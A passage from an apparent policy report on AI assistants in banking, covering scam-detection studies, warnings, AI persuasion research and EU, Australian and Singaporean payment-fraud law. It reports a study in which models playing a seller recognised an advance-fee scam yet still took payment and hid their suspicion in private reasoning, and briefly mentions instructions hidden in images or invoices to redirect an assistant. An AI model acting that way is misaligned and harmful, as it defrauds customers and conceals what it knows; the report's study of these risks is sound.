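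*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a bank's situation, using conversations in which a bank employee asks a customer about a flagged payment. At each turn, the model had to classify the payment as legitimate or as one of 18 types of scam, based on what the customer had said so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given five worked examples, was right 54% of the time. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on scam reports and similar conversations was right 75% of the time. At the customer's first telling remark, however, even the trained model was right only 56% to 58% of the time.

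Choosing the wrong type of scam is less serious than missing the scam. Nearly half of the trained model's errors confused closely related types, such as fake job offers and unpaid labour. The right type was among its top three guesses about 90% of the time, which may be enough to choose the next question. The bigger doubt is whether the study's customers behave like real ones. For privacy reasons, Charm Security, a security company whose staff co-wrote the study, generated the conversations artificially from real fraud calls. In the published example, a man who paid a "utility bill" with gift cards explains everything when asked and soon accepts that it was a scam, which makes him an easier test than Mr A, with his story about a wedding.

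Models have also had trouble judging how close a scam is to its end. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PreScam*, reconstructed 11,573 scam conversations from victims' reports and asked models to score, turn by turn, whether the scammer was about to make the final demand, usually for money. They measured how often a model scored a turn near the end above an earlier one, so guessing would get 50%. Four general-purpose models got between 63% and 70%, a formula that only counted the turns got 77.6%, and a small trained model got 83.4%. This weakness matters more to a messaging app than to a bank, because a customer asking to send £8,000 has already reached the final demand.

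Newer general models would probably do better on all these tests. For now, the results support using a language model to hold the conversation and a smaller trained model to estimate the risk. Starling's image checker already divides the work in a similar way.

### Recognising a scam without acting on it

A model can recognise a scam and still fail to warn anyone. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with a series of messages that made each fraud more credible, then more urgent, then more emotional. Apart from the strongest, the models resisted between 39% and 83% of the frauds. They did markedly worse when told to play a particular person than when acting as a general assistant.

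In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,648 scams, with one model playing the scammer and another the target. The scam succeeded in 4% to 5% of them. The target called it a scam in only about a third, and between 30% and 41% reached the turn limit without a resolution, often after the target had asked for proof or stalled. Stalling is enough to protect a simulated target with no money to lose, but if a bank's assistant stalls, the customer can still close the chat and pay.

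*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) found a wider gap between recognition and behaviour. Its models played a marketplace seller whose instructions amounted to an advance-fee scam. They recognised the scam in 472 conversations, and buyers paid less often in those. In 133 of them, though, the model still took the payment, and in 130 of those it never mentioned its suspicion outside its private reasoning. One model justified taking the payment by reasoning that it did intend to deliver the goods.

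A bank would not instruct its assistant to defraud anyone, so these figures don't predict how a bank's assistant would behave. But they do mean that a bank has to judge its assistant by the message the customer received and what happened to the payment, rather than by whether the word "scam" appears in the assistant's reasoning.

### Coached answers, false reassurance and impostors

A cover story works best when many honest customers could tell it too. If 1 genuine customer in 20 says a payment is for a kitchen, and scammers coach 1 victim in 20 to say the same, the answer is no evidence either way, and a payment that had a 1.8% chance of being a scam still has a 1.8% chance. An assistant that treats any plausible answer as reassuring will therefore release the payments of customers whom scammers have coached to give one.

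Follow-up questions help because cover stories usually lack detail. Someone buying a kitchen knows who is fitting it and probably has a quote. A scammer who is still on the phone can invent these details, but he has to do it quickly, and the answers may contradict each other. A change of story should also make the assistant more suspicious, since honest customers seldom change their reason for a payment.

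False reassurance is a particular risk when customers ask whether something is a scam, because people who ask are often already worried. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 payments they ask about are scams, and that the checker catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. It would clear 20 scams and 792 genuine payments, so about 1 in 40 of its all-clears would be wrong. That error rate is far higher than it would be for payments generally, and a customer given the all-clear by her own bank may stop looking for other signs of a scam.

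The assistant's wording can reduce the danger. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) includes a model's analysis of a recruiter's messages, which concludes that they are not a scam but tells the reader to check that the company exists. The advice to check is useful, but a bank's assistant would do better to leave out the verdict and write, "I haven't found a warning sign in what you've shown me. Before you pay, ring the company on a number you find yourself."

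Scammers can also imitate the assistant. One might text a link to a fake chat window, or phone with a synthetic voice and claim to be the bank's new AI helper. Customers who are used to an assistant that moves their money may find such a caller more believable. The bank can make imitation harder by keeping the assistant inside the app and never letting it phone or text anyone. It should tell customers about this rule before a scammer contacts them. If the assistant accepts screenshots, a scammer could also hide instructions to it in an image, as he could in an invoice.

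### Whether warnings change what people do

Experiments on warnings give encouraging results, but mostly for the early stage of a scam, when a warning is more likely to work. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) found that both blind and sighted people act on spoken warnings during scam calls. The calls stopped at the first step, where a voice tells the listener to "press one", so no participant had spent an hour talking to a sympathetic caller. According to the paper, the warnings might not work later in a scam.

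*ShieldUp!* (2025) tested a game that teaches players how scams work. After 21 days, players were still better at spotting scams in written examples than people who had received general awareness material or no training. The experiment didn't measure payments to scammers, and a scam is easier to spot in a quiz than in a call from someone pretending to be from the bank's fraud team.

*Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that time pressure was the trigger most clearly associated with victims' decisions to pay, and that triggers of this kind mattered most for people who were short of money. If time pressure causes people to pay, a pause should prevent some payments. But the link is only a correlation, and the study recommends randomised trials of cooling-off periods, extra steps and warnings that fit the situation. Until someone runs such trials on real payments, a bank has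 to guess the "chance of stopping" in the intervention rule, and whether a hold is worthwhile can depend on that guess.

### AI persuasion and a caller who is still on the line

The evidence that AI can change people's minds in conversation is much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three of them, participants chatted with either an AI model or a human about a UK policy, and rated their agreement with it before and after. AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had researched the topics in advance.

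The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked with the AI gave 21.3p more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked with a fundraiser gave 6.6p more.

Some of this should carry over to a scam victim. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, against 24% to 34% after talking with humans. The AI's effects faded, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, a 12.9-point shift in opinion had shrunk to 1.9 points, and they could detect no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This matters less for the customer with the £8,000, who needs to doubt her caller only long enough to hang up and check.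 But a romance scam victim has to go on doubting for weeks while the scammer keeps writing, so a bank would have to follow up one good conversation with others.

The research conditions differ greatly from those of a real scam. Participants were paid volunteers who risked at most £1, and nobody was arguing the other side to them. They and their persuaders were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. A romance scammer has become such a person. A safe account caller has had less time to build trust, but he has frightened the customer and may have told her to expect interference.

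The AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its writing, which also makes it hard for a bank to use. The models wrote about 294 words per message, against 54 for the debaters, and made far more factual claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A customer with a scammer on the phone won't read 300 words. Accuracy also helps less than a bank might hope, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones and participants could hardly tell them apart. Scammers can use the same models to write their own arguments.

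The bank's advantage over a scammer is that it can check whether any of its staff phoned the customer, keep her money where it is, and bring an employee into the chat she has already opened in the bank's own app. Once the bank has checked and paused her payments, the assistant could write: "I've checked, and nobody from this bank has phoned you. The caller is a criminal, and he will tell you to ignore this message. Your £8,000 is still in your account and I have paused your payments. Hang up now. A colleague is joining this chat." She may not believe this at first, and the caller will have an answer ready, but with her payments paused, she can keep her money without believing it immediately.

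## Duties in the European Union, Australia and Singapore

UK law lets a bank pause the £8,000 payment, and relies mainly on the Consumer Duty and the cost of refunds to make the bank do so. The European Union will soon legally require banks to pause such a payment. Australia has passed a law that requires banks to take reasonable steps against scams. In Singapore, the police can restrict the account of a victim who refuses to believe she is dealing with a scammer.

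### The EU regulation and its timetable

Current EU rules entitle customers to refunds for payments they did not authorise, but not for APP scams. The new Payment Services Regulation will change that for some victims. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the 27 national governments, agreed on its contents in November 2025. The Council adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

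Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). As of early December 2026, it is not yet law. A late change looks unlikely, because the same committee backed the deal in May by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

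The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text from April 2026, sets out the EU duties described here. Article numbers may change on publication. The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. If the EU publishes it in January 2027, banks will have to comply from October or November 2028. The rules will bind banks without national legislation, although member states may give victims wider refund rights.

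Until then, customers have strong protection only against unauthorised payments. In October 2026 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a Polish customer who had typed her login details into a fake bank website and lost about €700. Her bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026), a bank must refund such a payment immediately and can try to recover the money from the customer afterwards. The new regulation will partly reverse this by giving a bank that has good reason to suspect gross negligence 15 business days to investigate before it decides whether to pay.

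### When an EU bank must suspend a payment

Article 83 requires the customer's bank to check each payment for signs of fraud before sending it. The receiving bank must run its own check before it makes the money available. If the customer's bank cannot show her that both checks took place, it must refund the payment, unless she acted fraudulently.

Under Article 65, a bank with "objectively justified reasons to suspect" fraud must suspend the payment. If it lets the payment go through anyway, the customer bears none of the loss, even if she was careless, unless she acted fraudulently. The bank has to prove that it complied. As in the UK, an unusual payment is not enough on its own to justify suspicion. A failed name check is not enough either.

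The reasons can come from the bank's monitoring or from "any other relevant information available" to it. Article 83 restricts monitoring software to a list of data that includes payment history, device details and information on the payer, but doesn't mention conversations. A bank may therefore be unsure whether it can feed chats into that software. But under Article 65, the bank would find it hard to argue that it could ignore a message about a safe account when deciding whether to suspend the £8,000.

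Once the bank has suspended an ordinary transfer, it must explain the risk to the customer, tell her what it needs from her and make all reasonable efforts to reach her. It must also give her a way to contact it at any time. An assistant could do much of this, but money-laundering law forbids the bank to reveal that it has reported a suspicion to the authorities. The assistant may therefore explain why the payment looks like a scam but must not mention any such report.

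The bank has less time to decide than a UK bank. If it receives the order on Thursday 10 December, it normally has until the end of Friday, whereas a UK bank can hold the payment until the following Wednesday. Separate anti-money-laundering duties may delay the payment further.

A UK bank that warns a customer "This is a scam" and then makes the payment can at least try to argue that the customer was grossly negligent. Under Article 65, the same message would be evidence that the bank had reason to suspend the payment, and the customer's decision to ignore the warning would not excuse the bank for failing to do so.

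The position is less clear if the bank suspends the payment, asks what it is for and releases it when the customer says it is for a kitchen. The bank has then suspended the payment as Article 65 requires, but the customer could argue that her first message still gave it good reason to refuse. Article 65 leaves the decision to the bank after its assessment, and courts may have to settle how good that assessment must be.

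### Ten seconds for an instant payment

An instant transfer in euros must arrive within ten seconds of the order. That leaves no time for a conversation, so the regulation drops the duty to contact the customer first. The bank must decide whether to make the transfer based on its monitoring and whatever else it knows. If it refuses, it must tell the customer within the same ten seconds.

The conversation before the payment order therefore matters even more in the EU than in the UK, because the bank may have good enough reason to refuse the order only if the assistant has already passed on the customer's remark about the safe account.

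According to the regulation's recitals (its opening explanatory paragraphs), a refusal made entirely by software needs suitable safeguards for the customer's rights. The bank must also normally give the customer the specific reasons for the refusal and explain how to challenge it. An assistant could provide this information, but if it also decided the challenge, the bank would have trouble showing that it had suitable safeguards.

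A delay on raising spending limits may also help her. Customers will be able to set these limits, and if they raise one remotely, the increase will take effect after four hours by default. If her limit is below the amount the scammer wants, an assistant that handles her request to raise it should ask why she needs the increase, because her answer might reveal the scam hours before she can pay. She can opt out of the delay, but the opt-out is subject to the same delay.

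### Refunds when the scammer poses as the bank

Article 59 gives consumers a refund for one kind of APP scam, in which the scammer pretends to be the consumer's own bank. The bank must refund the full amount, without the UK's £100 excess or £85,000 limit. The consumer has to notify the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or give reasons for refusing. It can refuse only if it proves that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

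The scammer must also have used "communication channels attributed to" the bank, such as its phone number, email address or website. The summary in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* leaves out this condition and describes a scammer who pretends to be an employee. The condition could decide who bears the £8,000 loss. If the customer's phone displayed the bank's number, she has a good claim. If the caller withheld his number and only said he worked in the fraud team, the bank can argue that Article 59 does not apply. An assistant should therefore tell her to hang up, then ask which number appeared and advise her to keep the call record.

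The Portugal Brief points out that Article 59 doesn't cover scammers who pose as a police officer, a relative or an investment adviser. UK refunds cover all three. An EU victim of an investment scam would need to rely on a failure by one of the banks, such as not carrying out the monitoring or not suspending a payment it had reason to suspect.

The recitals define gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness", the same words the PSR uses. They also list circumstances to consider, including whether the bank gave "clear, specific and bespoke warnings" and whether the customer disregarded interventions directed at her. A bank that designed its assistant's warnings to meet the UK guidance would have a useful start on giving the warnings the recitals describe.

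The regulation may also help customers when a scammer deceives their payment agent. Under the new wording of Article 49, a payment is unauthorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent. A business whose agent followed instructions hidden in an invoice could argue that the fraudster modified the payment by substituting his own account number. But the bank could reply that the business had authorised the agent to choose the account.

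### Human support, "not only chatbots"

Parliament also announced that users must have access to human customer support "(not only chatbots)". The legal duty, in Article 53, is narrower. A bank must offer free human support when a customer reports the loss, theft or misuse of her login details, card or other payment instrument, or when she wants the bank to unblock one of these instruments. Staff who speak an official language of the country must be available at least during business hours.

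A customer who asks an assistant to make a payment is doing neither of those things. Article 65 requires the bank to provide a way to contact it about a suspended payment at all times, but doesn't require a person to answer. If she writes about the safe account at 2pm on a Thursday, the bank could apparently leave the whole conversation to its assistant without breaching Article 53. The bank must let her report immediately, even at 11pm on a Saturday, that the scammer has her passcodes, but staff may not be there until Monday.

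The regulation gives customers a right to human support but sets no maximum wait. That right would have done little for Jack, the Revolut customer who waited 23 minutes for the right team, unless the bank also answered quickly. The regulation also requires yearly fraud training for employees who design, maintain or offer payment services, which should include those who build an assistant that sets up payments.

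### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, passed in February 2025, is meant to cover banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms. It requires each business to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Which steps are reasonable depends on factors such as the size of the business and the scams its customers face. A business must also report what it learns to the regulator and respond to customers, which includes giving them an accessible way to report scams and make complaints. Under a separate governance duty, it must have policies for meeting these requirements.

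The duty to disrupt begins when a business has "actionable scam intelligence", meaning reasonable grounds to suspect a scam. The customer's message would almost certainly provide those grounds. The Act does not specifically require the bank to hold her payment at that point, but doing nothing would be hard to defend as a reasonable step. A bank that blocks a genuine payment while it investigates has some protection from being sued, which can last up to 28 days, if it acted proportionately and in good faith.

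The maximum penalty for a company's most serious breaches is the greater of about A$52.7 million (the figure when the Act passed) and three times the benefit the company gained. If a court cannot work out the benefit, it can use 30% of the company's turnover during the breach instead. Breaches of the detailed sector codes carry a lower maximum, which starts at about A$10.5 million.

None of this entitles the victim to an automatic refund. She can complain to the bank and then to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, the country's counterpart to the UK ombudsman, or sue for damages. In court she has to show that a business broke its duties and that this caused her loss. A telecoms company that let the scammer fake the bank's number may have to pay part of her compensation.

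The duties in the 2025 Act bind a sector only after the government designates it, and the codes need separate approval. In late November 2025 the Treasury was still consulting on the designations and the content of the codes. A bank planning an assistant for Australian customers in December 2026 needs to check which designations and codes have since taken effect.

### Singapore's two schemes

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. It covers phishing in which a scammer poses as a legitimate organisation, gets the victim to enter her login details on a fake website and uses them to make payments she did not authorise. The bank's duties are specific:

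- impose a 12-hour pause on high-risk actions, such as adding payees, after someone activates a new digital security token
- send real-time alerts about those actions and about outgoing payments
- provide a way to report fraud at any hour and a control that lets customers block their own accounts
- watch for accounts that a scammer is rapidly emptying, and block or hold the payments.

Liability for the loss follows a fixed order. The bank pays if it failed in one of its duties. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company failed in its own, such as filtering scam texts, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

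The framework would not cover the £8,000, because she sends the money herself. It still affects how a bank should build an assistant. A scammer who has just activated a token on his own phone must not be able to avoid the 12-hour pause by asking the assistant to add the payee.

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, deals with victims who insist on paying. If police have reason to believe that someone is about to send money to a scammer, they can order banks to restrict that person's accounts. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days. The customer can ask for access to money for living expenses and can appeal the order to the Commissioner of Police. The government described these orders as a last resort, for use when attempts to persuade the victim have failed.

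Such an order could have protected Mr S, who kept paying "Alice" after his daughter had warned HSBC. It might also have prevented the Philipps' transfers, because a police officer visited them before they lost any money. Under the UK's Banking Protocol, officers can visit a customer and reason with her, but the scheme itself gives them no power over her account.

One objection is that the state is stopping a competent adult from spending her own money, perhaps because an officer has mistaken a real relationship for a scam. The time limit and the appeal reduce that harm but don't remove it. The power is easier to justify when a customer is about to send her savings to a fake fraud team than when she wants to help a partner her family distrusts.

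An assistant has no power to make such an order, but its record could help police decide whether they need one. The record should show what the bank told the customer and what she replied, so that police can tell whether she refused to believe a clear explanation or never received one.

### The £8,000 in four places

In the table's scenario, the customer tells the assistant about the fraud team and the safe account, then sends the same amount by domestic bank transfer.

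| | Must the bank stop the payment? | Must it offer a person? | Who bears the loss if she pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, December 2026 | No rule expressly says so, but the Consumer Duty makes it hard to justify doing nothing | No express rule, but the ombudsman would probably expect it | Usually her bank and the receiving firm, £3,950 each, and she loses up to £100 |
| EU, once the regulation applies | Yes, it must suspend the payment, or decide within ten seconds if it is instant | Only for reporting misuse or unblocking, at least in business hours | Her bank, if it failed to suspend. Otherwise her bank if the caller used its channels, and probably she does if he did not |
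| Australia, once banks are designated | It must take reasonable steps to disrupt the scam | The Act does not expressly require one | She does, unless she shows that a business broke its duties and caused the loss |
| Singapore | Not under these two schemes, unless police order a restriction | Neither scheme expressly requires one for this conversation | Usually she does, because the phishing framework does not cover payments she makes herself |

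### Refunds by default or liability for failure

The UK refunds most victims whether or not their bank did anything wrong. Australia makes compensation depend on a breach of duty, and so does Singapore for phishing. The EU combines the two approaches by requiring refunds for bank impersonation and imposing liability for failed checks in other scams.

One argument for default refunds is that a victim would struggle to prove the bank was at fault, because she doesn't know what its software detected or what other banks would have done. With a default refund, she doesn't have to prove fault at a time when she may have lost her savings. It also gives the bank a reason to prevent scams that no rule requires it to catch.

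In an invented example, 100 customers each lose £8,000, and a better assistant costing £150,000 would prevent half the scams. Under the UK split, the sending bank would save 50 × £3,950, or £197,500, which is more than the assistant costs. If refunds instead depend on a failure by the bank, and only 20 of the 100 victims can prove one, preventing half of those cases would save the bank 10 × £8,000, or £80,000. The bank would then have no financial reason to buy the assistant, even though it would prevent £400,000 of customer losses.

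A regulator could close that gap by deciding that a reasonable bank would buy the better assistant. The Australian model is supposed to work this way, backed by large penalties. But the regulator has to know what good assistants can do and keep its standard up to date, whereas a bank that covers most scam losses has its own reason to find out what they can do.

The EU recitals give the main arguments against refunding everyone: a general right to refunds would be disproportionate and very costly for banks, and it might make customers less careful. The cost is real, and other customers may end up paying some of it. The UK's experience so far offers little support for the claim that refunds make customers less careful.

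A stronger argument for liability based on failure is that it can apply to everyone who helped the scam succeed. The UK makes only the sending and receiving firms pay, even when a scam began with an advert on social media. Australia's law can make the platform pay the victim directly. The EU will go less far, requiring platforms that fail to remove fraudulent content they know about to compensate banks for certain refunds, including those for bank impersonation.

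Making a bank's liability depend on what it knew can also discourage it from asking questions. An EU bank must suspend a payment when it has reasons for suspicion, but its assistant will find fewer reasons if it never asks why a customer is paying. The duty to monitor payments doesn't fully solve this, because it doesn't require a conversation. Australia's duty to take reasonable steps to *detect* scams works better here, since a bank could breach it by failing to ask. Under the UK's rules, a bank doesn't save money by not asking if it has to refund the customer anyway.

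This customer has already told the assistant her story. Where a bank is liable only if it failed in its duties, the chat may be the best proof that her bank had reason to act, and the bank holds the only complete copy. She should be able to download it from the app without first bringing a claim.

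## Should an assistant be held to the standard of a human teller?

If the customer tells a cashier that "the bank's fraud team" wants her to move her £8,000 to a safe account, the bank is usually responsible for what the cashier does next. Under the rule of vicarious liability, employers are liable for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. What employees learn in their jobs can also count as the employer's knowledge. Neither rule fits if she types the same words to an AI assistant, because software is not an employee and perhaps nobody at the bank has read her message.

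Courts have so far held the company that runs the software responsible, so it is fairly clear who answers for an assistant's mistakes but much less clear how good the assistant has to be.

### Why the rules about employees don't fit

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong another committed. An assistant is not a person in law and cannot commit a legal wrong, so the bank cannot be vicariously liable for what it does. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, reached this conclusion in a statement on AI harms in July 2026. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that an employer is still liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. This rule applies if a fraud specialist at the bank pastes a customer's message into an AI tool and releases the customer's payment without reading the answer.

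The statement does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) expects them to find it persuasive.

It is harder to decide what the bank knows when a customer has told only its assistant. A company has no mind, so courts treat what certain people know as the company's knowledge, and they choose those people according to the purpose of the rule they are applying. A bank trains its cashiers to report suspected scams, so it could hardly deny knowing what one of them had heard. An assistant's record of a conversation is better than a cashier's memory, but the bank also holds millions of other records that no employee has looked at, and it would be unreasonable to treat the bank as knowing what they all contain.

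### When the assistant says something false

In the best-known case about a company's chatbot, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. It told him that he could travel on an ordinary ticket and claim the lower fare afterwards. The page it linked to indicated that he could not, according to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, and the airline refused to pay.

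Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In passages that barnoldlaw (2024) quotes, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline had to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and had not done so. Lerners reports that the tribunal did not expect customers to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt, the customer, C$812.02 in total.

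*Moffatt v Air Canada* is a small claim from another country, and Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, points out that the tribunal cited no authority for the duty it found. But the Taskforce took a similar view of English law, concluding that a firm will generally be liable for a chatbot's careless false statement if it presented the chatbot as communicating on its behalf. No English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of anyone, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). Still, a bank would struggle to argue that an assistant in its own app was not communicating on its behalf.

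Whether this helps the customer depends on what the assistant writes back.

- "Yes, our fraud team does sometimes ask for that." This is a false statement she has every reason to rely on, and the bank is probably liable for her loss.
- "I've told our fraud team", when no alert has gone out. This is false too, and it may stop her from ringing the bank herself.
- "What is the sort code?" The assistant has ignored the danger without saying anything untrue, so *Moffatt* does not help her.

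An assistant built to complete requests is most likely to fail by giving the third reply. After *Philipp*, the bank's duty of care does not normally require it to question a clear instruction, so a common law claim would have to rely on the possible exception for a bank that knows something its customer does not. The customer would have to show that the bank knew what she had told the assistant.

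### Whose knowledge counts when software acts

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2*. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency platform. Its programmer, Mr Boonen, had set the program to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each if the platform ran short of other prices. In April 2017 a failure at Quoine caused such a shortage, and Quoine's software bought ether for two other customers at far above the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 must have known the buyers were mistaken. But nobody at B2C2 had heard of the trades until the next morning.

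The majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output and its behaviour reflected his choices. The judges also counted anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. B2C2 would have lost if he had foreseen, or ought to have foreseen, that kind of mistake and had designed the program to exploit it, even if he had not foreseen this particular failure. B2C2 won because he had not met that test.

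Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented, writing that "computers are outworkers, not overlords." He thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood on learning what had happened, and B2C2's staff had understood at once.

Both approaches can be applied to a customer who told only the assistant, although the case concerned mistakes in contracts and does not bind English courts, and a language model may answer the same message differently on different days. On the majority's approach, it would count against the bank that its designers knew customers fall for safe account scams and that some would mention them in a chat. It would also count against the bank if staff had found in November that the assistant was ignoring such messages and had left it running. On Mance's approach, a court would imagine an employee reading the customer's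 message, and any trained employee would have recognised the scam.

The two approaches could give different answers for a new scam, unknown to the designers, that a sensible employee would recognise. The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human looking at the trades, because both sides had chosen to trade without one. That reasoning is weaker for a bank customer, who has not agreed that nobody will read her messages and may well assume that telling the assistant means telling the bank. Mance's approach therefore seems to fit her case better.

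Banks need grounds for suspicion before they can delay a payment, so they have their own reason to want what a customer tells the assistant to count as information the bank has. A bank that uses the chat to justify a hold cannot easily tell an ombudsman later that it never knew what the chat contained.

The question matters little for most victims of UK bank transfer scams, because the refund rules don't require proof that the bank knew anything about the scam. It matters more for card payments, international transfers and losses above £85,000.

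### Assistants from a vendor, and chatbots the bank does not run

Many banks will buy their assistant from a technology company, but the customer's contract is still with the bank. As Which? (2026) told the FCA, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a firm to provide its services with reasonable care and skill. The Taskforce also discusses non-delegable duties, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. A party with such a duty is responsible for the work even if it was not careless in giving the job to AI. It is uncertain whether a bank owes such a duty to a customer who is being scammed.

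Suppose an update from the vendor stops the assistant recognising safe account scams. The bank has to deal with the customers who lose money, and can then claim against the vendor. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes this kind of claim for a contribution from the developer. The amount the bank recovers will depend mainly on the contract. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, the bank bears any loss above that. The vendor may in turn have no claim against the company whose language model it used, a position that A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the "squeezed middle".

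The customer might also sue the vendor directly, because the Taskforce thinks a company that builds software for one narrow purpose is likely to be liable for harm it should have foreseen. She would have to prove carelessness. The UK's strict liability for defective products, which requires no such proof, does not normally cover pure software, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Law Commission is reviewing that limit.

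If a customer instead tells a general chatbot that her bank's fraud team has told her to move £8,000, and asks how to add a payee, the bank does not know about the scam because it does not receive the message. It is also not responsible for the reply, because it has not presented the chatbot as its own.

The chatbot's provider might be liable for the customer's loss. Wong suggests that the provider's duty depends on what it says the product can do. Marketing a chatbot as an "intelligent assistant" could imply a service comparable to a human secretary's, and a competent secretary would tell the customer not to pay. He expects courts neither to let a general disclaimer remove the duty entirely nor to extend the duty to everything the chatbot offers to do. The Taskforce considers developers of general models unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses, but they can foresee that people will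 ask a chatbot about a strange phone call. Wong doubts that, in practice, one person's loss would often justify suing a large AI company.

### Four possible standards

None of this settles how well a bank's own assistant must perform. According to Health & Protection, the Mills Review said the regulatory framework was designed for "decisions made by people, approved by people". The Consumer Duty's test of a prudent firm will be hard to apply until firms have more experience with assistants.

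The table applies four standards to two customers. One has told the assistant about the fraud team and the safe account. The other is dealing with the same caller, but he has coached her to say the £8,000 is for a kitchen and given her a fitter's name and a convincing quote.

| Standard | Customer who mentions the safe account | Customer with the kitchen story |
|---|---|---|
| Same conduct as a competent teller | The assistant must recognise the scam, say so plainly, and get the payment stopped | It must ask sensible follow-up questions, but may accept good answers |
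| Same results as staff | It may fail her if it protects enough other customers | It must stop about as many coached customers as staff do |
| Higher than staff | It must also check at once whether the bank called her, and protect her whole account at any hour | It must compare her story with everything the bank can lawfully see, such as signs of a long phone call |
| Lower, with compulsory hand-off | It must notice the danger and pass her to staff before the money leaves | It may do nothing, because nothing she says triggers a hand-off |

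### The same conduct as a competent teller

The human-teller standard requires a bank to ensure that its assistant does what a competent, trained member of staff would have done. The bank chose to replace a cashier with software, and the customer should not lose protection because of that choice. The standard is also familiar. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that AI is entering areas where human behaviour has set the norm, and that American courts already judge such behaviour by asking what a reasonable person would have done.

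Britain is applying a human standard to self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A government consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes testing for that level by looking at behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, because people find it easier to describe careful driving that way than in statistics. It also notes that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. By the same reasoning, a bank could not defend its assistant by showing that its own staff often miss scams.

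An assistant can be held to the purpose of each step a cashier would take, even though it cannot see the customer or take her to a private room. It can partly replace the private room by getting her payments paused and then telling her to hang up.

A more serious objection is that comparing the assistant to a teller draws attention away from the people who built it. A commentator in Lawfare argues that a focus on the technology lets engineers "dissociate themselves from the harms they impose on others". According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce likewise looks for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed a system. An assistant that was never tested might still handle one conversation well by luck.

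It may be best to judge a customer's claim on her chat and use the bank's test records for regulation. A customer can download her chat and show that any cashier would have recognised the scam, but she cannot see the test records, so she would usually fail if she had to prove careless testing. The regulator can demand those records and act on poor testing before anyone loses money.

### The same results as staff

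Customers care more about keeping their money than about how the bank protects it. A standard based on results would let a bank use methods that human tellers don't have, provided that they work at least as well as a teller's.

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) thinks a purely human benchmark is too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Because there are often too few AI systems to compare with one another, he would compare each system with humans and AI as a single group. The system would be negligent if it caused injury more often than that group does in the same activity.

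Suppose that staff talk to 1,000 scam victims in a year and fail to stop 400 of them (40%), while assistants across the industry talk to 9,000 and fail to stop 2,700 (30%). The combined failure rate is 3,100 out of 10,000 (31%). A bank whose new assistant fails 35% of the time would be negligent, even though the assistant fails less often than staff. The same assistant might have passed in the first year, when few assistants existed. The standard therefore becomes stricter as assistants improve, without a regulator having to rewrite it.

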